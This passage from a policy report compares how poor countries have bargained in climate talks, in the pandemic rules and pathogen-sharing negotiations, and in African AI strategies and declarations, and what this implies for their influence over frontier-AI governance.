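Vulnerable countries also compete with one another. Until the last hours in Paris, the small island states resisted other groups' requests to be named as vulnerable in the agreement too, chiefly to protect their own preferential access to climate finance. Poor countries do not always vote together either. Liberia and Yemen, both LDCs, were among the eight states that opposed the resolution on the court opinion.

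Larger members tend to have more influence within a group because they have the staff to coordinate topics and write first drafts. Differences within AOSIS became clear in Paris, where the Pacific islands held their own meetings. In *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations*, Betzold, Castro and Weiler link changes in the group's cohesion to the growing number of topics and negotiating groups. Coordination also takes time that a small delegation could spend negotiating.

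### What it took to win, and what AI diplomacy offers

AOSIS and the LDCs demanded minimum shares in Baku but did not get them, even though they had many of the same advantages there as in the negotiations where they succeeded.

| Condition | 1.5°C goal | Loss and damage fund | Court opinion | Minimum shares in Baku | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state has an equal say in the decision | yes | yes | yes | yes | only in UN bodies |
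| Visible moral claim | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Scientific backing | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
| Rich allies | yes | late | yes | no | some |
| One narrow demand | yes | yes | yes | yes | not yet |
| Little immediate cost to rich states | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the demand |
| Result | weaker wording | fund without enough money | non-binding opinion | failure | – |

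The three successes differ from Baku most clearly in having rich allies and a low immediate cost, though four cases are too few to prove a rule. Poor states have won principles, institutions and legal arguments that committed nobody to a specific payment, but they did much worse when they asked for fixed sums.

Consensus rules helped poor states in Paris and Sharm el-Sheikh, but Vanuatu needed only a majority in the General Assembly. In AI diplomacy, neither the autumn calls nor the Global Dialogue gave poor countries a decision they could block, but a General Assembly majority could ask the ICJ what states owe one another when AI systems developed on their territory cause harm abroad. The climate opinion's reasoning on private companies might help, though lawyers would dispute how far a duty about environmental harm extends to a cyberattack. The answer would also come slowly, since Vanuatu's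 campaign took six years, and frontier AI could change greatly in that time.

Low-income countries have a fair moral claim over AI because they are exposed to risks they did not create, but the harm is harder to see than climate damage. Photographs can show a flooded atoll, but an AI-assisted attack on a ministry looks much like any other computer failure, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved. Many of these governments also want more AI sooner, so they cannot simply present themselves as its victims.

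AOSIS had a number from climate science, 1.5°C. The UN's Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report give poor countries evidence to cite, but neither has produced a comparable agreed threshold, and the Finnish-Norwegian call mentions capability thresholds without setting any. AOSIS also got governments to commission a report on its chosen question. The Scientific Panel chooses the subjects of its own short briefs, so a low-income state would have to persuade the panel's experts rather than governments.

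Finland and Norway could be rich allies, since their call already includes a clause on access for every region. A low-income state could ask them to support a goal as narrow as the islands' was, such as giving every country security alerts at the same time. The climate record suggests they would agree to this more readily than to paying salaries in thirty emergency response teams, though the salaries would do more good. A group that asks for money should try to get the amount, the payers and a date into the founding text, because the loss and damage fund received most of its pledges at its launch.

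Low-income states would also have to choose a coalition. The G77 has many members, but China, which negotiates alongside it, hosts several frontier developers and would have as much reason to resist limits on training AI models as Saudi Arabia has to resist limits on oil. China and Zambia, an LDC, already co-chair a group of friends at the UN on AI capacity-building, which could be a good place to ask for training and equipment. The LDCs would do better to agree on their own wording for any demand that would constrain Chinese companies before taking it to the G77.

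## What pandemic rules show about duties without means and bargaining over access

In the climate talks, poor states had votes and moral claims but little that rich states needed. In global health, by contrast, international law has placed the same demanding duties on every government since 2007, and outbreaks have sometimes left poor countries with virus samples that vaccine makers elsewhere want. The duties have led to much less capacity than the law required. Poor states have used the samples to secure one working agreement with drug companies, and a second agreement is still unfinished.

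### Core capacities and the 2012 deadline

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on stopping diseases from spreading across borders. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote them in 2005, and the regulations now have 196 parties. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that might become an international emergency.

To do that, a government needs what the Regulations call core capacities. *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations* counts eight, including laws, funding and an office that communicates with WHO. In practice, a nurse in a district clinic has to recognise an unusual illness, a laboratory has to identify it, and an official with the authority to contact WHO has to hear about it the same day. Airports and ports need their own arrangements for sick travellers.

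States had until June 2012 to build all this and could ask for two two-year extensions. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* called the grace period a necessary compromise, given how hard many developing states would find the work. At the deadline, 42 of 193 states declared that they had met it and 118 obtained an extension, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015). The other 33 did neither. By November 2014, 64 states claimed to comply, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do.

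By then, West Africa was in the middle of its Ebola epidemic. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had the same legal duty to detect outbreaks as Switzerland, but the virus had circulated in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, mostly in those three countries.

An expert committee reviewed the requests for a second extension. One government explained that it had fallen behind "due to protracted emergencies caused by conflicts over three decades". Others lacked staff or were running vaccination campaigns that competed for the same money. The committee recommended giving more time to every state that asked, but complained that attention had gone to extending deadlines instead of expanding capacities. It had little alternative, because the Regulations contain no penalty and refusing an extension would not have helped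 states build the capacities they lacked.

Rich states' obligations were much looser. Under Article 44 of the Regulations, states are to help one another "to the extent possible", so each donor decides what is possible. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* lists limited international support, weak oversight and competing domestic priorities among the reasons for the failure.

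### Self-reported scores and external evaluations

States rate their own capacities every year. Since 2016 they have also been able to invite a Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign and domestic experts score the country together and publish the result. Both assessments use five levels, which WHO converts to a score out of 100.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of score for 93 states that had both in the same year at least once between 2016 and 2023. Its authors all work for WHO, which designed the tools. Self-reported scores were 13 points higher on average. The gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023, by which time WHO had brought the wording of the two questionnaires closer together.

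The poorest states overrated themselves about as much as the richest. The gap between self-assessed and external scores was 11.5 points in low-income countries and 11.0 in high-income ones, and was largest in lower-middle-income countries, at 16.9. However, external evaluations are voluntary, and a government that invites inspectors probably has less to hide than one that does not. Even in the latest round, states significantly overrated the work of their national focal point, the office that has to notify WHO.

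Self-reported scores in WHO's African region, which contains most low-income countries, have averaged around 50 out of 100 in recent years, compared with about 65 worldwide. *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 66 in the Western Pacific in 2023. It also found that the Pacific island states needed particular help with financing, food safety and diseases that spread from animals. Several of those states were on the World Bank's last single list of fragile states.

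These scores are not very reliable. The scores of nine Western Pacific states moved by ten points or more within the three years that Xiao and colleagues studied. Kazakhstan's fell from 88 to 67 between 2021 and 2023, according to *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia*, while the share of its economy spent on health hardly changed. A review of studies, *Learning from COVID-19*, found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer COVID-19 cases, but some of them had many deaths. A ten-point difference between two countries is therefore weak evidence of which one would cope better.

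Like the health rules, the Paris Call on AI gives every signatory the same duties. But it lacks a preparation period and outside checks, both of which helped under the health rules. Those rules gave states five years to prepare and eventually provided for outsiders to check the results.

### More duties and some money

WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 except for states that had rejected them, such as the United States. The amendments create a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help states carry out the rules. They also expand the core capacities governments are supposed to have, which now include the ability to counter misinformation during an outbreak.

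Poor states had asked for dedicated funding but received a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which has no large fund of its own. It is meant to identify what countries lack and match them with existing sources of money.

The main new source of funding is the Pandemic Fund, which governments and foundations set up at the World Bank in 2022. It awarded $338 million in its first round of grants and $547 million in its second, for projects in 75 countries, or about $12 million per country. The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad. The two rounds together covered about 8% of one year's shortfall. The grants also end after a few years, while laboratories need to pay their staff indefinitely.

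Other aid is falling. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that WHO and the World Bank founded, reports in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* that development assistance has dropped to levels last seen in 2009. It is also hard to tell what the money achieves. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health charities, complained to WHO's members in May 2026 that the latest report on the Regulations did not show which capacities had improved that year or where international funds had gone.

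Even so, the Pandemic Fund is more than any of the AI texts of 2026 offers.

### How Indonesia used its virus samples

Since the 1950s, a WHO network of laboratories had collected influenza viruses from around the world, free of charge, and passed them to vaccine makers. Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 bird flu samples around the start of 2007. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without the government's permission. Indonesians probably could not have afforded the vaccine, or got it before richer buyers did.

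Indonesia had a strong bargaining position because H5N1 had killed almost 100 people there by the end of 2007, more than in any other country. Companies wanted recent samples because flu viruses mutate and a vaccine made from an old strain may work poorly. International law also did not clearly forbid Supari from withholding samples. The Health Regulations require states to share public health information but do not clearly require them to share the virus itself, and the Convention on Biological Diversity recognises states' rights over their genetic resources.

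Critics accused Indonesia of putting the world at risk, and they had a point. Without samples, foreign laboratories could not check whether the virus was becoming resistant to drugs or better at spreading between people. If the virus had changed in either way, Indonesians would have been among the first victims. But earlier complaints about unequal access to vaccines had produced nothing comparable to the negotiations that began within months of Supari's decision.

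The talks lasted four years. The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic strengthened poor countries' position, because rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine and donations reached poor countries only after the worst had passed in many places. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

### What companies pay for flu viruses

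The framework is an example of access and benefit-sharing, in which a country that supplies something gets a share of what others make from it. Countries send samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential to the WHO network. A company that wants the samples signs a binding contract with WHO, even though the framework itself is not a treaty.

A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a menu that includes donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine it produces, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO had secured promises of roughly 400 million doses by the late 2010s. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies and their host governments would let those doses leave the country during a pandemic.

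Money has arrived more reliably. Companies that use the network owe WHO a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments made the deal. WHO had collected more than $200 million by the early 2020s and has spent most of it on laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in countries that need them, with no special payment to Indonesia for its viruses.

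The framework has a gap that has grown more important since 2011. Its contracts cover physical samples, but companies can now design some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which anyone can send by email. A company that works only from published sequences may never need to sign a contract.

### Three years to a treaty without its main annex

COVID-19 repeated the inequality of 2009 on a larger scale. Vaccines took 17 months to reach low-income countries, according to the GPMB, and in the later mpox emergency they took almost two years from the start of the outbreak. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in early 2022, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, in May 2025.

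Developing countries negotiated mainly through two blocs. The Africa Group spoke for the continent, and the Group for Equity was a looser cross-regional alliance whose membership has varied. Third World Network counted 37 countries in the group in November 2025, while Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, counted 33, including Bangladesh, Brazil, China and India. Some of these have large drug industries, so their interests differ from those of a country that buys all its vaccines.

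The blocs mattered more because of how the talks were organised. Until May 2024, governments negotiated the treaty and the amendments to the Health Regulations in two separate groups with the same deadline. The chairs also split the treaty text among parallel sessions, so a mission with one health specialist could not send anyone to the sessions on most articles. In April 2025 one session ran through the night, and negotiators settled the final text in the early hours of the 16th. As in the climate talks, a small delegation had to rely on colleagues from its bloc, and no record shows which clauses would have been different if it had attended the sessions it missed.

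The developing countries' biggest gain was Article 12, which provides for a pathogen access and benefit-sharing system. Manufacturers that join it would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The blocs also won Article 9.5, which obliges states to adopt policies on attaching access conditions to public funding for developing pandemic products. *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), published by the non-profit medicines developer DNDi, describes the article as one of the treaty's few binding commitments.

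Developing countries did worse on technology. Many wanted the Agreement to require companies to share manufacturing knowledge in a pandemic, but it relies on transfer on mutually agreed terms, so a company can refuse. Developing countries also failed to get the details of the access system into the Agreement. Governments postponed those details to an annex, so the 20% share does not yet bind anyone. The Agreement cannot open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

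| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Flu viruses with pandemic potential | Pathogens with pandemic potential; influenza undecided |
| Companies' products | At least two commitments from a menu | Target of 20% of production, half of it donated |
| Yearly payments | $28 million in total | Planned, amount not agreed |
| Genetic sequences | Outside the contracts | Included, terms disputed |
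| Status in December 2026 | Operating | Not open for signature |

### The annex in December 2026

Negotiators have been working on the annex since July 2025, and their first disputes were about procedure. At the November 2025 round, Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, asked to go through the text line by line on a shared screen, and the Africa Group supported the request. Norway, speaking for a group that included Britain and Canada, was open to "different modalities and smaller groups", according to Third World Network. The developing countries largely got the procedure they wanted. A small mission has good reason to prefer a single meeting with a shared text, even if the work goes more slowly.

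The following month, more than 80 states proposed complete draft contracts for companies to sign. They wanted these in the annex so that the obligations would be clear before anyone received a sample. According to Buder, the European Union and other industrialised countries replied that heavy obligations from the earliest stage of research could slow science, burden small firms and drive users to get samples elsewhere.

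The original deadline was the Assembly of May 2026. As it approached, African states rejected a new draft, and Pakistan warned against turning the annex into "a face-saving exercise for a strained multilateral system", according to Health Policy Watch's *Tense start to final pandemic agreement talks*. The Assembly gave negotiators another year. Its decision also made binding contracts with WHO an explicit part of their task, which Buder thinks leaves less room for voluntary promises. Third World Network reported that Guyana, speaking for Barbados and other Caribbean states, praised the developing countries for their unity.

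Two designs have been under discussion since July 2026. Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, samples and raw data would stay with the countries or regions that collected them. To use them, a manufacturer would have to accept the local institution's terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several ways to get access. Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequences so that people could trace their origin.

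The African model gives the supplying country more control, but someone has to run a secure laboratory and database and answer requests within hours during an outbreak. Most low-income countries could not do this alone and would have to hand their samples to a regional institution. Much would then depend on who funds and directs it.

James Love, who heads the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, supports benefit-sharing but thinks both sides are looking for leverage in the wrong place. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) that a company can often get a pathogen from another country, and that proving which sequence went into which vaccine may be technically impractical. He would impose the obligation to share benefits when a company seeks authorisation to sell its product. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports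 that Pakistan's delegate answered a similar argument in November by saying that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

Love is probably right about the weakness. Indonesia had an unusually strong position in 2007 because so many of the cases were there. In a fast pandemic the virus soon reaches dozens of countries, and any of them can publish the sequence. The United States, which has left WHO, has also been negotiating health agreements directly with African governments that would give it samples outside the multilateral system. But his remedy would give the decision to the governments whose markets companies depend on. If Malawi refused to authorise a vaccine, only Malawians would suffer, so poor states would need the treaty to bind Europe's regulators.

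Reports differ on the mood of the talks. In September the EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned that ideological polarisation could derail the Agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). A week later, at the eighth round, developing-country blocs from almost every region again insisted on binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Yet delegations from both camps described that round as calm, and some saw no reason to hurry (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The delegations had still not agreed on which pathogens the system should cover.

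At the ninth round, from 2 to 13 November, Algeria spoke for the Africa Group and for Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, which belong to a different WHO region. It rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". The round ended without an annex. Governments now aim to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That Assembly will also elect WHO's next director-general. In *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, Patnaik (2026) reports that delegates discussed the candidates in the corridors during the November talks.

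An extra year of talks also takes up diplomats' time. The formal rounds and informal consultations between 22 June and 13 November 2026 took up 37 working days, about a sixth of a diplomat's year. The July round and the Global Dialogue on AI opened in Geneva on the same day. The November round clashed with COP31 and the Paris signing, which already clashed with each other. Many small missions in Geneva put the health talks first, because a poor country had more to gain from a share of vaccines than from a two-day discussion of AI.

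### Travel bans after the Omicron report

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa noticed a coronavirus variant with an unusual number of mutations. They published its genetic sequence, and South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November. The Health Regulations are designed to encourage this behaviour. Neither country is poor, and South Africa had some of the best sequencing laboratories in the world.

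Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day. The European Union and the United States followed within days. The American restrictions also covered Malawi and Mozambique, two low-income countries that had not yet reported a case. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. South Africa's government said the bans punished it for its skill in sequencing, and a leading South African virologist warned that the loss of flights was delaying the chemicals his laboratories needed to track the variant. The United States lifted its ban at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely among Americans.

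Governments had known about this problem for years. In 2014, many of them banned travel from the countries with Ebola, going beyond WHO's recommendations. According to WHO, the committee that reviewed the Regulations that November noted that a state may take such extra measures only under certain conditions. It also noted that WHO should ask for the public health reasons and may say so publicly if a state gives none. An affected state can request consultations, but these rules don't compensate it for lost trade, and they did not deter anyone from imposing travel bans in 2021.

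A government deciding whether to report can expect some help, worth h, and fears a ban that would cost it c. Let p be the chance of a ban if it reports, and q the chance of a ban if it keeps quiet and someone else finds the outbreak. On money alone, reporting pays only if

h > (p − q) × c

Suppose that help is worth $5 million, a ban would cost $200 million, and the chance of a ban is 60% if a government reports and 40% if it stays silent. Reporting then brings $5 million of help but raises the expected loss from bans by $40 million. To make reporting worthwhile, other states would have to promise about $58 million in compensation whenever a ban followed a report. They could also make a ban after a report less likely by agreeing not to impose blanket bans. Better detection elsewhere would reduce the gain from silence, because a government that didn't report would be more likely to face a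 ban anyway.

The numbers are invented, and governments also report outbreaks for better reasons, such as protecting their own citizens. South Africa reported Omicron even though it had seen how countries with Ebola were treated. But a finance minister who remembers the travel bans of December 2021 may ask the health ministry to run another test before reporting.

The same incentive would apply to AI incidents. If a government discloses that criminals used a model to break into its tax records, it may frighten investors and invite more attacks, while a neighbour that cannot detect such break-ins keeps its reputation. To get early reports from poor countries, any alert system needs to protect the countries that send them.

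### What poor states could withhold in AI

The comparison with pandemic rules fits AI much less well when it comes to bargaining over access. A dangerous virus may appear first in Indonesia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a vaccine maker in Europe then needs samples or genetic data from that country quickly. Frontier AI developers can build their next model without anything that only Malawi's government can supply. Poor countries have some things that developers and testers want, such as speakers of languages that models handle badly, but a company can usually find those speakers elsewhere or release the model without them.

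A low-income country that refused to share reports of AI incidents would also mostly hurt itself. Its own agencies would lose the chance of getting help, and most frontier developers would hardly notice, whereas companies and foreign governments felt the loss at once when Indonesia withheld its samples.

Even a state with something to trade would have no international body to trade through. WHO can sign a contract with a vaccine maker, collect its yearly payment and distribute the proceeds, and it had run a flu laboratory network for half a century before the 2011 framework. No international body can yet sign such a contract with an AI developer. Love's idea of attaching conditions to sales fits AI better than an exchange of samples does, and it resembles Macron's proposal in his message to the Bridgetown summit. As with vaccines, however, the governments with large markets would set the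 conditions.

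## What African AI policies say about frontier risk

States with little to withhold must rely on persuasion, so they need to know what they want. Africa has 21 of the world's 25 low-income countries, and since 2024 its governments have adopted a continental AI strategy, a joint declaration and a growing number of national plans. Almost all of these documents treat AI primarily as a means of development. They discuss disinformation, biased systems and cybercrime at some length but mention loss of control or the testing of frontier models only in passing, if at all.

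### The African Union's strategy

Ministers of the African Union (AU), to which all the continent's states belong, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. One of the strategy's fifteen areas of action is technical standards for safe and secure AI. The section on safety is about two pages long and defines a safe and secure system mainly as one that intruders cannot get into and that does not leak data. This is closer to ordinary computer security than to what AI safety institutes test.

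The section's list of threats comes from a paper the British government published for the Bletchley summit. The list is divided into digital risks such as fraud and cyberattacks, political risks such as fake videos, and physical risks from AI built into infrastructure and weapons. The strategy also describes how AI could make a conflict worse. If a system wrongly predicts an attack, one side raises its readiness, and the other responds in kind.

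One recommendation goes further and gives the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, the job of leading Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not explain what those risks are or suggest a position on them.

The practical measures are more modest. The Commission is to designate a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, host an annual conference on the subject and set up an expert group on AI and peace. No measure in the safety section involves testing a frontier model or asking a developer for access to one.

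The strategy gives several reasons why Africans have so little presence in international bodies. Most meetings take place in expensive cities in rich countries, governments often do not hear about them, and few officials can follow the technical discussions. Many of the African experts who do attend have moved abroad. The proposed remedies include a public calendar of events, joint positions before major meetings and training for diplomats. The African Group uses similar methods in climate talks, but Africa has no settled group of negotiators for AI yet.

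### The Kigali declaration and the Peace and Security Council

In April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 of Africa's 54 UN member states, all but Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, signed the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Global AI Summit on Africa, 2025) in Kigali, Rwanda. Its preamble refers to the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, but none of its commitments concerns frontier models or safety tests. They cover skills, data, computing power, markets, investment and national policy. The signatories also endorsed an African scientific panel to study the risks and opportunities of AI on the continent.

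The African Union's Peace and Security Council, a group of 15 states that deals with conflicts in Africa, has held three sessions on AI. After the first, it called for a global compact on AI, asked the AU Commission to study AI's effects on peace and democracy, and requested a common African position (*Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)*). In March 2025 it also requested an African Charter on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by Amani Africa, a research institute in Addis Ababa.

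By the third session, in April 2026, neither the study nor the common position was finished. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/MIN/COMM.1339 (2026)* asks the Commission to speed up both. It also calls for African control of AI technology, for data to stay on the continent, and for technology transfer that includes disclosing source code. Ministers expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation and AI weapons, and endorsed "meaningful human control", a phrase used in debates on autonomous weapons. The communiqué does not mention frontier models or the bodies that test them.

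Dersso and Habu (2026), writing as outside observers in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, credit the ministers with a more sober view than in 2024, when the same body was mostly enthusiastic. They also list subjects that still need more attention, including drone warfare, data centres' use of water and electricity, job losses and facial recognition, but like the ministers they leave out loss of control.

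### Scoring thirteen strategies and 35 statements

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, compared how African governments present AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. (Their introduction mentions 12 countries, but the method section and the table have 13.)

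The researchers judged each document by hand because there were too few for software to sort reliably. They recorded each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and amount of detail about institutions. They divided the governments' public statements into those that mainly promote growth, those that stress rules and those that do both.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

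All 13 national strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Country | Low-income | LDC | Safety in strategy | Safety in statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | no | no | high | high |
| Nigeria | no | no | high | medium |
| Kenya | no | no | medium-high | medium-high |
| Ghana | no | no | medium-high | medium |
| Rwanda | yes | yes | medium-high | medium |
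| Ethiopia | yes | yes | medium-high | low |
| South Africa | no | no | medium | medium-high |
| Zambia | no | yes | low | low |
| Côte d'Ivoire | no | no | low | low |
| Benin | no | yes | low | not scored |
| Mauritania | no | yes | low | not scored |
| Senegal | no | yes | low | not scored |
| Egypt | no | no | low | not scored |
| Uganda | yes | yes | not scored | low |

Rwanda and Ethiopia, the only low-income countries among the 13 with strategies, both scored higher than Egypt, so poverty does not explain these scores. But Ethiopia's leaders sound less worried about AI than its strategy would suggest. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." AU leaders named him their champion for AI in February 2026.

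The scores are rough. With 35 statements from 11 sources, each government's rating is based on about three statements. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language difficulties, and they do not report whether an independent second reader would have given the same scores. They also do not list the strategies they read, so where a country has published several versions, it is unclear which one they used. In their discussion, they count Ethiopia among the governments that focus on adoption, although its strategy has one of the better safety scores.

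A more serious problem is that the published tables rate safety as a whole on one scale. The study's main finding is that structural risks get little attention, but no score measures them separately, so readers have to trust the authors' overall impression.

The AU's strategy largely supports that impression. Its safety section deals mainly with disinformation, hate speech, surveillance and cyberattacks. But the strategy also mentions existential risk, explains how AI could escalate a war, and raises the concern that foreign models could impose foreign views of the world. Iluobe and Selvan are therefore right to call structural concerns peripheral, but they go too far when they conclude that existing policies seem to give these concerns no attention.

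The Peace and Security Council's decision of April 2026 fits the study less well. Iluobe and Selvan class technological dependence as a structural risk and find little about it in the policies they reviewed, but the ministers made it their main theme. The decision contains little about loss of control, which is consistent with the study.

African governments therefore worry much more about who owns advanced AI than about whether its owners can control it. The leaders' calls of autumn 2026 focus more on control than on ownership, and offer little to a country that fears depending on a few foreign companies.

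### National policies and the states without one

Kenya published its national AI strategy in March 2025. *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counted it as the 16th in Africa. The strategy itself, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), discusses the country's concerns about AI before explaining AI's strategic importance. According to Iluobe and Selvan, those concerns include lost jobs, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from data they gather locally.

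Kenya's Senate is also considering a bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu and first read on 2 April 2026, that would create an AI Commissioner, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The Commissioner could inspect AI systems, demand access to training data and issue enforcement notices, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026), which adds that the bill borrows heavily from the European Union's AI Act. The bill sorts systems into four levels of risk and bans those in the top level, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

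The bill could in principle cover frontier models. Its definition of a high-risk system, reproduced in Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, covers systems that pose significant risks to health, safety, rights or social welfare, and leaves the details to later regulations. But Kenyan officials would have to obtain training data from companies that may have no office in the country. The largest fine, according to the headline of Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*, is 5 million shillings (about $39,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer. In June, the accountancy firm EY (2026) still described the bill as a proposal.

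Nigeria, which was on the World Bank's last single list of fragile states, has an AI strategy with a formal method for assessing and classifying risks, according to Iluobe and Selvan. The strategy also ties AI to the government's goal of a trillion-dollar economy. Rwanda's 2023 policy, one of the oldest on the continent, aims to make the country Africa's AI laboratory and a champion of responsible AI. Ethiopia wants to be a continental centre of excellence and already has a state AI institute, whose director briefed the Peace and Security Council in April 2026.

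South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment in April 2026. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it the same month because its reference list included academic works that did not exist. An AI tool had probably invented them, and nobody had checked. South Africa has more AI researchers than almost any other African country, so the mistake suggests that even a relatively strong ministry can lack staff with time to check a document properly.

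Iluobe and Selvan read the public statements on AI from Uganda, a low-income country, as enthusiastic, with little about safety. In 2024 the African Union listed Uganda among the countries that deal with AI alongside other new technologies. Benin, a least developed country, has had an AI and big data strategy since 2023, focused on data infrastructure, skills and local projects.

Zambia, also an LDC, launched its strategy in November 2024 with technical help from the Tony Blair Institute and contributions from Finland and the American aid agency USAID, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies*. The strategy runs only to the end of 2026, and the American government has since closed USAID. Foreign help can speed up the writing of a strategy, but Zambia will have to look for new backers when this one expires.

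Most of Africa's poorest states had no AI policy when the African Union last took stock. The annex to its 2024 strategy names six countries with a stand-alone strategy and ten more that had taken significant steps. Of Africa's 21 low-income countries, only Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda appear in either group. The other 18 are Burkina Faso, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, the Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Madagascar, Malawi, Mali, Mozambique, Niger, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Some may have started work since, but in July 2026 Iluobe and Selvan still wrote that the overwhelming majority of African states had no AI strategy or governing framework.

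Regional texts may fill part of this gap. Whitehead (2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*) reported in November that a draft was before the East African Community's ministers. The bloc includes Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, which could adopt a regional text with far less work than writing their own. Six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared framework in July (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led that effort, so here too the drafting capacity came largely from outside government.

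### Budgets, staff and legal force

Few of the promises in these texts come with money or legal obligations:

| Text | Main promises | Money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU strategy (2024) | Safety centre, yearly safety conference | No total | None |
| Kigali declaration (2025) | Scientific panel, investment fund | Target of $60 billion | None |
| Peace and Security Council decision (2026) | Common position, AI fund, AI centre | No total | Mostly requests to the AU Commission |
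| Kenya's strategy (2025) | Infrastructure, skills, governance | Estimated need of Sh152 billion | None |
| Kenya's bill (2026) | AI Commissioner | Depends on future budgets | Binding if enacted |

The $60 billion fund is to draw on governments, companies and charities, but the declaration does not specify how much each would pay or by when. Divided equally among the 52 signatories, it would come to about $1.15 billion per country. That is close to the Sh152 billion (roughly $1.2 billion) that Kenya alone estimates it needs, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. Kenya's figure is a cost estimate that has yet to be funded. A year after Kigali, the Peace and Security Council was asking the AU Commission to speed up the creation of an African AI fund.

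The African Union (AU) wants African governments and companies to pay for most of the continent's AI development. But its strategy acknowledges that African private finance for AI is insignificant and that the AU's own staff lack some of the skills and tools needed to carry it out.

Progress on the safety centre has been slow. The strategy scheduled the creation of centres of excellence for its first phase, covering 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council directed the Commission to "explore" a general AI centre for research, policy coordination and training, but gave it no safety-testing role. The strategy's first full review is due in 2027, and governments could use it to ask what happened to the original plan.

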